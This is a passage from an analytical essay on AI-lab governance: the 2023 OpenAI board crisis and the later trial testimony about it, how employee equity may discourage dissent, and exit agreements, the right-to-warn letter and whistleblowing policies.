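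The directors didn't give in that night. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told reporters that the directors were prepared to test whether the staff would leave. Meanwhile, investors were looking for legal ways to force the board to reverse its decision, and rival companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Later in the week the board agreed to bring Altman back, and Sutskever voted for his return. By the end of the month OpenAI had a new board without Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Taylor (2023) named D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers as colleagues and made stabilising the company one of the new board's first aims.

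### The testimony

The directors explained their decision in much more detail under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and Musk's lawyers used the board's firing of Altman to attack his honesty.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", as AP reported. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight and his manipulation of the board's processes, together with complaints from two of his senior managers. For example, she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. This didn't surprise her, because the board was used to knowing little, but she concluded that Altman didn't want to help it oversee him. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam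 Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports similar testimony from Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, who said the whole board had been extremely concerned that nobody told it in advance. Zilis wasn't a neutral witness, because she has children with Musk.

McCauley went further in recorded testimony to the jury, saying that Altman's deceptions had encouraged a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

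Murati's evidence came closest to a safety issue. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided one new model didn't need that review. Peters reports in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied* that she answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with the company's senior lawyer, Jason Kwon, whose account didn't match Altman's, and then made sure the model was reviewed. The safeguard worked only because Murati checked Altman's claim. Even so, she described her concerns about him as "completely management related".

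Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safety in more general terms, saying it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This is probably the best case for treating the dismissal as an attempt at restraint, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe to release, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet.

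His 52-page memo was a weaker basis for that case than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever believed what she told him, and it didn't occur to him to check it with Kwon or several other people named in the memo. He didn't know whether the model in the safety dispute had gone through the review. He said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and at the trial he criticised the legal advice it had accepted.

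Altman denied trying to deceive anyone. He told the jury he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the board and acknowledged a breakdown of trust. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other new directors.

On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were late, the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. It also wasn't asked to decide whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they were right to fire him. The witnesses testified about 2023 under oath, but they had reputations and fortunes to protect, and no court has ruled on which of them to believe.

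### Why the staff signed

#### Money

When the board acted, employees had a pending tender offer from the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, and possibly other investors, to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer would have closed at the beginning of December, but nobody had wired the money yet. The following Monday, Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

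The amounts were large for ordinary staff as well as founders. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of Business Insider reporting. Someone on those terms would earn about $800,000 a year, more than 60 percent of it in equity. Microsoft had said it would match OpenAI's pay, but only verbally, and some employees doubted it would.

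The most direct evidence for the money explanation comes from employees who spoke anonymously to Business Insider. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes one as saying that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Staff regarded Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and they could have lost their stock options by moving there. Threatening to leave therefore made little sense as a way to protect their OpenAI shares unless they expected not to have to go.

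The threat was only partly a bluff, however. The same insiders said that employees were ready to leave for other AI start-ups, in which case the board would still have lost its workforce. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to his start-up, Inflection.

Money can't be the whole explanation. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, helped to dismiss Altman, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had cared mainly about the share price. He also testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he wasn't worried about losing his equity, though he may remember his motives as better than they were.

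#### Loyalty

Many employees posted messages of support for Altman that weekend, and hundreds used the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Altman had hired many of them or worked with them for years, and some must have signed out of loyalty to him.

But Murati and Sutskever, the two most prominent signatories, had both tried to convince others that Altman was a bad manager. Murati had written a list of complaints about him in September 2022 and supplied most of the evidence for Sutskever's memo. She still stood by her criticisms at the trial. Loyalty to colleagues explains their signatures better than loyalty to Altman, and the phrase employees kept posting was about their colleagues.

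Some of the apparent loyalty also came from social pressure, and several employees later said they had felt pressured to sign. By Monday afternoon, only about 30 of the company's 770 employees had not signed, and anyone who refused would be working for Altman again if the letter succeeded.

#### Anger at an unexplained decision

The text of the letter fits this explanation best. Its signatories criticised how the directors had dismissed Altman, questioned the directors' competence and complained that they had provided no written evidence for their allegations. Nadella made the same complaint at the trial, where he called the board's handling "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the lack of candour, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

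Anger at the board doesn't explain why the staff wanted Altman back, though. They could have asked for an independent investigation, or for new directors who would hear the evidence and then decide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, held a similar view. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should resign but refused to sign the letter because it didn't call for the new board to be independent. Almost nobody else withheld a signature for that reason.

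#### Fear of collapse

Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. "I felt like I put my life into it," he told the court. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board hadn't followed a process people could trust. Customers were already enquiring at Anthropic and another competitor, Cohere, in case OpenAI stopped functioning. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that Sutskever used the phrase "Hail Mary" (a desperate last attempt) and connects it with the dismissal. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* instead applies it to his call for Altman's return, which would be further evidence that he was trying to save the company.

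Fear of collapse, unlike the other explanations, can account for signatures from people who disagreed about Altman. Even an engineer who thought the board was right would have a reason to sign. If 500 colleagues left, the company could no longer train a leading model, and nobody would want the engineer's shares. The engineer would be better off if the board gave in quickly, and one more signature would make that more likely. Each new name would also make the collapse look more certain to people who hadn't signed. The count rose from about 500 to 747 within a day, as this reasoning would predict.

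The company was at risk of collapse mainly because its staff might leave, so the staff had partly created the danger they feared. That doesn't make any individual employee's fear irrational.

The four motives overlapped, and because 97 percent of the workforce signed, the number of signatures doesn't show how much each motive mattered. Fear of collapse was probably the main reason the letter was nearly unanimous, and the tender offer meant that everyone who held shares stood to lose more money in a collapse. Because the board hadn't explained Altman's firing, staff had very little reason to put either concern aside. Personal loyalty to Altman has the least support among the signatories whose views are on record, although it may have mattered more to the hundreds of others.

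### Why the board gave in

The board had the legal power to keep Altman out, and used it for a weekend while executives, investors and Microsoft pushed for his return. It agreed to reinstate him only after the staff letter. The investors' threats of legal action came at about the same time, so the letter alone may not have been enough. But a legal victory would have done the directors little good without anyone to run the company.

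This result is surprising if Toner meant what she said about destruction, because a threat to ruin OpenAI shouldn't move directors who would accept its ruin. But Microsoft's offer changed the threat. The staff could now continue the same work under the man the directors had just dismissed, at a company with no nonprofit board above it. If the directors held firm, they risked losing any influence over the technology, whereas a settlement at least let them negotiate over who replaced them.

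The threat could also work even if some signatories were bluffing. The directors couldn't tell which ones were, and if only a quarter had meant it, OpenAI would still have lost about 187 people, almost a quarter of its workforce.

In five days the staff overturned a decision by people with full legal authority over the company, which is some evidence of employee power. But they had help that a campaign for caution is unlikely to get. Microsoft promised everyone a job, investors wanted the same outcome, and the senior managers signed first. Altman discussed when to send the letter, and Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft it. Staff who wanted OpenAI to delay a profitable model would have had to resist most of these people.

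The workforce had decisive power and used it against the board that was meant to restrain the company. According to Bloomberg's account of the trial, Altman was dismissed and returned five days later "after employees protested". AI News reports that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for the new board and vetoed at least two, though Nadella described this as making suggestions. Either way, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gained a voice in choosing the people who would oversee OpenAI, which the old structure had tried to prevent.

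### The board's silence

The best defence of the staff is that they had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who wouldn't say what he had done. Nobody asked them to give up their shares to prevent a dangerous release, so the episode doesn't show whether they would have. A safety-minded researcher could have signed the letter in good conscience, believing that OpenAI under Altman was safer than the same team inside Microsoft with no charter.

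The directors don't seem to have thought they needed to persuade the staff. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board apparently relied on Murati to make the decision look legitimate, but she wouldn't tell her team that her own complaints had helped cause it. Toner testified that Murati kept waiting to see which way things would go and didn't realize that her own position would determine that.

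A fuller explanation might still have failed. Murati texted Altman on Sunday night that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive, and she already knew much of the evidence, which Sutskever had written down. Both signed the employees' letter anyway, but by then the company was already breaking up, and each had good reason to think that only Altman's return would stop it. Ordinary employees might have reacted differently if they had heard about the safety review and the ChatGPT launch on Friday afternoon, before Microsoft had offered them jobs, though the tender offer would still have been in danger.

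They waited a long time for those details. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023), but she did not give an extensive account until May 2024. The jury in Oakland heard Murati's evidence about the safety review two years later.

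## Whether equity pay discourages dissent

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had an equity sale about to close. Employees of frontier AI companies usually hold equity with no sale pending, and its effect on their willingness to dissent is harder to see. Sceptics say it gives them a financial reason to stay quiet, while optimists say it has made many of them rich enough to speak up or quit.

### How equity affects an employee

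The loss of unvested shares discourages people from resigning for any reason, whether on principle or to take a year off.

Employees' vested shares lose value if investors think the company is falling behind its competitors. An employee who campaigns for a slower release may therefore be putting their own savings at risk, along with those of their colleagues.

An employee who is fired can also lose the chance to sell their equity. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises this problem with OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, so it can generally dismiss them without showing cause. Employees who could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed may not feel safe disclosing anything, whatever OpenAI promises in the policy.

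Savings reduce any pressure that equity pay puts on employees not to dissent. Someone with $5 million in savings can lose a $2 million grant and still never need another job.

### The cost of dissent

The financial cost to one person is roughly:

cost of dissent = chance of losing the job × (unvested shares + lost sales) + expected fall in share price × vested shares held

"Lost sales" means how much less the employee eventually gets for vested shares because of dismissal, for example if the company excludes former staff from a tender offer. The chance of losing the job is the extra chance that dissent creates, which is 100 percent for someone who resigns. The fall in share price is a fraction, such as 2 percent.

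The same loss hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so it helps to divide the cost by the employee's savings outside the company. In an example with illustrative numbers, three employees of a private AI company are thinking of criticising it in public. Each has a 50 percent chance of being dismissed for it and expects the criticism to lower the share price by 2 percent. Dismissal would reduce the value of their vested shares by a fifth.

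| | New hire | Four years, nothing sold | Four years, mostly sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Vested shares held | none | $10 million | $2 million |
| Lost sales if dismissed | none | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Savings outside the company | $0.1 million | $0.4 million | $5.4 million |
| Cost of dissent | $1 million | $2.2 million | $1.24 million |
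| Cost ÷ savings | 10 | 5.5 | 0.23 |

The employee who has sold started with the same $10 million of vested shares as the one who hasn't, but sold $8 million of them and kept about $5 million after tax. Speaking out would cost this person more dollars than it would cost the new hire, but less than a quarter of their savings, while the new hire would lose ten times theirs. The employee who hasn't sold, with $12 million on paper, is in a similar position to the new hire and would lose the most dollars of the three.

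A private complaint to a manager has a much lower expected cost. If it carries a 5 percent risk of dismissal and doesn't affect the share price, the expected loss is $100,000 for the new hire and $200,000 for the long-serving employee with unsold shares. Equity should therefore discourage public criticism far more than internal complaints, unless managers regularly punish people who complain.

An offer from another employer can also offset much of the cost. If a rival would give the new hire $1.5 million of equity, losing the job means losing only $500,000, and the expected cost of speaking out falls from $1 million to $250,000. But a researcher who thinks every frontier AI company is reckless can't take that offer in good conscience. For the most worried people, equity is a reason to stay in the industry as well as in their current job.

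### What OpenAI's staff hold and when they can sell it

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That month, OpenAI also abolished its vesting cliff, a rule that required new employees to stay for six months before any of their equity vested. According to the newspaper, the company wanted new staff to take risks without fear of being dismissed before they had received any shares.

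Suppose someone receives $2 million of equity that vests evenly over four years, and leaves after five months. They keep about $208,000 under the new rule, instead of nothing under the old one. That makes resigning early somewhat easier, but the other $1.8 million is still a reason to stay.

OpenAI has arranged large share sales for its employees. In October 2025 staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back almost $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Both sales were open to former staff, so people who had left could still sell their shares. But as a private company, OpenAI decides when the next sale takes place and who may join it, so an employee who plans to criticise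 the company has no guarantee of being invited.

A stock exchange listing would remove most of that uncertainty. OpenAI confidentially submitted its paperwork to the US financial regulator in June 2026, but said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier for a private company (Mawson, 2026, *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*). By late October, observers expected it to list in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

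### What Anthropic's listing changed

The average Anthropic employee's stake of about $44 million doesn't show what a typical employee owns. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. Those 600 would own at least $60 billion of the staff's $232 billion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives a lower estimate of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more.

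Much of this equity cost the employees very little. According to Cameron, they held about 1.8 billion stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), with an average price of $2.91. They also had more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Someone with an option at $2.91 gains about $80 at the offering price of $83, and would still gain more than $38 if the price halved. Early employees could therefore remain very rich after such a fall, but a researcher who joined just before the listing doesn't have this protection.

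The value of employees' equity can still change quickly. Those options and awards average about 547,000 per employee, so each $1 drop in the share price costs the average employee $547,000 on paper. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.30 on their second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The average employee's holdings therefore lost nearly $5 million in value in one day.

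Most of them couldn't have sold in time to avoid it. Companies that list their shares usually impose a lock-up, which bars insiders from selling for a period so that a rush of sales doesn't depress the price. Fore reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day, and that another 35 percent will become available after the company publishes its 2026 results. Further releases follow over the next year. Someone with $10 million of stock could therefore sell up to $1 million of it, before tax, in November. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, adds that many employees can't even give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

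During the lock-up, employees can see what their shares are worth but can't yet sell most of them, and speaking out could reduce what they eventually receive. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes a recent example of what can go wrong. Shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, fell sharply in the six months after it listed, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

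Once the restrictions end, dismissal will no longer stop anyone from selling vested shares, because they can be sold on Nasdaq whether or not the seller still works at Anthropic. MarketWatch notes that former employees were already among the people allowed to sell on the first day. The "lost sales" in the formula should fall close to zero, and employees can build up savings to live on if they lose their jobs for dissenting. However, US law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, so a researcher who discovers a serious hidden danger can't sell first and disclose it afterwards.

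### Shares that employees plan to give away

Some of this wealth will go to charity. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The company also matches employees' donations at up to three to one and has put about 5 percent of its shares into a charitable fund.

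Equity could still discourage dissent among employees who plan to give their money away, because the size of their gifts depends on Anthropic's share price, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. These employees have less to lose personally if the shares fall, and they have already decided that they can live without most of the fortune, but charities would receive less. If an employee gives $1 million of stock and the company matches it at the full rate, charities receive $4 million. If the price drops 10 percent before the donation, they receive $400,000 less.

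So a generous employee can have a strong reason to protect the share price too. The moral philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new money was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to affect extreme poverty. A researcher who agrees might decide that a public quarrel with Anthropic would mean fewer lives saved elsewhere. I think this could restrain some safety-minded researchers more than the prospect of personal wealth, because it lets them keep quiet with a clear conscience.

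### Shareholders with few votes

Employees at Anthropic mostly can't influence the company as shareholders, even if they own a large part of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. They keep that 50.1 percent even if they give away 98 percent of their stock.

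Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a class of stock, Class E, only for employees who aren't founders. It has no economic value and carries a vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes as specified protections.

The votes may matter most in a dispute with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic who choose most of its directors. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, staff would have a formal say in a conflict much like OpenAI's in 2023, when people who held equity defeated directors who held none. They could use it to defend a cautious policy against bad trustees, or to remove good trustees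 who were costing everyone money.

### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has measured whether equity silences AI researchers, but economists have studied the question in ordinary companies. The most relevant study, *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), examined the stock options that American companies accused of misstating their finances gave to employees below the top executives. These companies granted more options while they were misreporting than in other years, and more than comparable companies did. Among them, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

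This is what one would expect if options bought employees' silence, and the study suggests that managers may have granted them partly for that purpose. It can't prove that options had this effect, because companies didn't grant them at random. A firm that was inflating its results might also have been growing fast and granting more options to hire people who expected stock.

Money matters to whistleblowers in other ways. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them. The share was 41 percent in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, quit under pressure or had their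 responsibilities significantly changed after coming forward.

Freeman, Kruse and Blasi found the opposite effect for a different kind of misconduct. For *Worker Responses to Shirking Under Shared Capitalism* (2008), they asked workers at more than 300 sites in 14 companies what they would do about a colleague who wasn't working hard enough. Workers whose pay depended on the company's performance were more likely to say they would confront the colleague or tell a supervisor, though they may be less willing to do so in practice than they said.

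The findings fit together if employees who own shares act to protect their value. These employees would report a lazy colleague, who costs shareholders money, but stay quiet about false accounts, which keep the share price up until someone exposes them.

Some AI dangers, like the lazy colleague, threaten the value of the shares. If a researcher finds that a model leaks customers' files, equity gives them a reason to speak up inside the company, because an early fix protects the shares. But a decision to cut two months of safety tests to beat a rival may raise the share price, while most of the risk falls on outsiders. Equity then gives the researcher a reason to stay silent. It is therefore likely to encourage dissent least on the risks that a company already has the weakest commercial reasons to address.

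### Captured or free?

Equity may discourage dissent even among employees who aren't greedy. A new researcher may have a large unvested grant, a mortgage and little cash, while someone with four years' service may have most of their wealth in one company. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios for *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* that even clients with very large equity awards often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Some researchers also fear that AI will soon automate their work and end their chance to earn so much, which gives them another reason not to risk a grant now.

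Equity can also change who joins a company. Axios reports that some researchers wanted to get stock in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had privately worried about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission. A company could become less cautious by attracting people who cared more about the equity, even if equity never changed anyone's mind.

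The opposing case is that top researchers are about as free to dissent as any employees. They can find another job in days, often with a new equity grant that replaces the old one, and those who have sold shares may not need a job at all. A factory worker who reports a safety violation may lose the family home, while a researcher with $20 million in an index fund risks only some social discomfort and less additional wealth.

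Some researchers have used that freedom. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before the shares began trading, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Anyone who left then gave up any unvested equity shortly before it became much easier to sell. Two senior colleagues still at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Hubinger, a manager, wrote shortly before the share offering that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control.

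These cases show that equity doesn't silence everyone, but they are weak evidence about the average employee, because people who stay quiet to protect their shares don't say so publicly. Hubinger's and Marks's warnings also did little to threaten the share price. In its own filing, Anthropic warned investors of catastrophic and existential risks to humanity, and they still paid a record price. An employee who repeats a warning the company has already given probably costs shareholders nothing.

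A campaign to stop a particular line of work could cost employees much more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve the next generation of AI, and the company says in its filing that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Suppose employees forced it to suspend that work for a year and the share price fell by 10 percent. At the offering price, the staff would lose about $23 billion, or $4.4 million each on average. Someone who proposed the suspension would have to persuade colleagues to accept that loss, and it would be hard to keep the argument entirely about safety.

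Wealth also makes it easier to leave than to stay and object. A researcher who has sold $5 million of shares can resign quietly and retire. If they still own shares, they have a reason to stay quiet afterwards, since criticism could lower the share price. Managers who want to move fast may be quite comfortable with such an exit.

Equity probably does discourage the kinds of dissent that would do most to slow a company down, especially among people who haven't been able to sell. It does much less to stop internal complaints, general warnings or quiet departures. Anthropic will provide a better test in 2027, when thousands of employees can sell a large part of their holdings. If equity has been keeping worried researchers quiet, more of them should start to speak publicly about specific decisions once they have sold. If few do, then either money wasn't what kept them quiet or they had little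 they wanted to say.

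## Exit agreements, the right to warn and whistleblower law

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose even their vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit papers

The promise was a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person agrees not to criticise a company. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on May 17, 2024, in a report that Willison (2024) quotes. The agreement lasted for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Former employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

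Companies often offer departing staff extra money for a promise like this, but OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. A researcher who resigned from most companies with $3 million of vested shares could keep them and say what she liked, as long as she revealed no secrets, while at OpenAI she could lose them all for giving one critical interview. A California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

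Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build artificial general intelligence responsibly. He has said that he had 60 days to sign the exit papers or lose his vested equity, which by his estimate made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He refused to sign. A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from revealing internal information, but he could criticise OpenAI and tell people what he had given up to do so.

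Someone who had signed couldn't safely say even that much. When former employees said nothing bad about OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were content or had signed a contract, so a single refusal to sign was unusually valuable.

Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. A few days later Vox published leaked documents. Gizmodo reported that they had the signatures of Altman and other senior executives on terms that put former employees' equity at risk. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, since chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, but it makes it hard to blame the terms on the personnel department.

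OpenAI gave way on May 23, six days after the first report. It told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise to them. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

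OpenAI kept some power over its critics because confidentiality agreements stayed in force and it still decided who could sell shares in a tender offer. CNBC reported that in at least two earlier sales, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. William Saunders, a former safety researcher who had signed the exit papers, told TIME in June 2024 that he might lose access to equity worth millions by giving an interview. OpenAI had told him it didn't intend to enforce the agreement, but he couldn't be sure it would let him sell.

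This was a real concession, and it seems to have lasted. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI answered that it had no non-disparagement clauses apart from mutual ones. Former staff could also take part in its big share sales of 2025 and 2026. If OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, as it said, giving up the threat to do so cost it no money. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief accusing the company of betraying its mission. Under the old terms, any of them who had signed the exit papers would have been risking all their vested shares.

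It is less clear how many people kept quiet because of the exit agreements. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the model-testing organisation METR, had signed them. She wrote in 2024 that she couldn't recall the financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements and informal punishment mattered more. For example, a company might lose interest in joint research with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on the staff. OpenAI's retreat did not remove either of these pressures.

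### The right-to-warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter criticising the industry's rules. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, so Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working in the industry. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

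The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. **No gagging agreements.** A company will not stop people from criticising it over risks, or punish them for it by interfering with vested equity.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees can take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and can verify that the process hides their identity.
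3. **Open criticism.** Employees can also raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **A last resort.** A company will not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should try it first.

Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, gave examples of reporting channels that would and wouldn't qualify. A phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and bury the complaint would fail. A good channel would send the report to every director and to outside experts at the same time, so that nobody inside the company could suppress it. If the company promised an answer within 30 days and none came, the employee could go to a reporter, revealing as little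 as possible.

The signers wanted these promises from companies because the law gave them little protection. American whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. An accountant who finds that her employer has faked its revenue can report it to the financial regulator and, in some cases, collect a share of the fine. In 2024 very few laws covered the development of advanced AI. A researcher who thought a company was about to release a dangerous model after a week of hurried testing usually had no offence to report, because no law required the company to test for longer. Kokotajlo made this point to TIME, and Saunders added that nobody can hold a company to account if information about its mistakes can't get out.

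### The objections

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to letting employees publish confidential information. He argued that safety staff need to attend sensitive meetings, and that colleagues won't invite people who might take what they hear to a newspaper. He called the letter "a massive crack" in the trust that safety work depended on. Amanda Askell, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions even though they knew she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

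Both could be right about their own employers. A careful researcher at a company that wants to hear objections loses little by having a right to publish that she will almost never use. If managers don't want to hear objections, they may well respond to that right by excluding her from discussions, but people at such a company also have the greatest need for a way to raise concerns outside it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI suggests that going to the board wasn't safe either. The researcher says he sent directors a memo about weak security and got an official warning from the personnel department. When OpenAI fired him in 2024, its main stated reason was that he had leaked information, but he says it also told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

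In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton complained that the signers accused the industry of recklessness but gave almost no details. In the accompanying New York Times report, Kokotajlo's only specific charge was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Newton also thought such letters included surprisingly little about what safe development would look like.

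The signers explained in the letter, as Newton acknowledged, that their confidentiality agreements forbade them to say more. Nanda instead wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed because any company trying to build such powerful systems should guarantee the right in advance.

I find Nanda's answer stronger than the confidentiality argument, because people can reasonably ask for protection to raise concerns without proving that there is already something to warn about. Confidentiality explains why the signers didn't describe particular incidents, but outsiders can't check whether there were any serious ones. It also doesn't address Newton's point about safe development, since the signers could have proposed testing standards without revealing any secrets.

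### An engineer with no broken rule

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare the policies and laws that followed. An engineer in California helps to train a frontier AI company's next model but isn't on its risk team. She sees test results that, in her view, mean the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company has run every test it promised to run, and a committee has read the results, judged the danger acceptable and approved the model for release in three weeks. The engineer thinks the committee is wrong, but nobody has lied or broken a rule.

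If her company followed the four principles, she could send her analysis anonymously to the board, a regulator and an independent body. If they did nothing, she could tell a reporter as much as was necessary to explain the danger.

### What the companies promise

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged, among other things, that staff needed the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI denied trying to block such disclosures. That October it became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a much longer one.

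OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which people can raise without alleging any breach. They can speak to their managers, go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous hotline that the same team runs. They can also approach outside authorities, including regulators, Congress and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. However, the policy lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct.

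If she uses the hotline, compliance consults people who know the subject and asks whether the right decision-makers have acted on enough information. It can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. It can also conclude that the company has already made the decision properly and take no further action, which is likely in her case because a committee has read the results that worry her. OpenAI says this review is not "a formal investigation", which it reserves for misconduct. It promises to tell her when the review ends, but sets no deadline that would guarantee an answer before the release.

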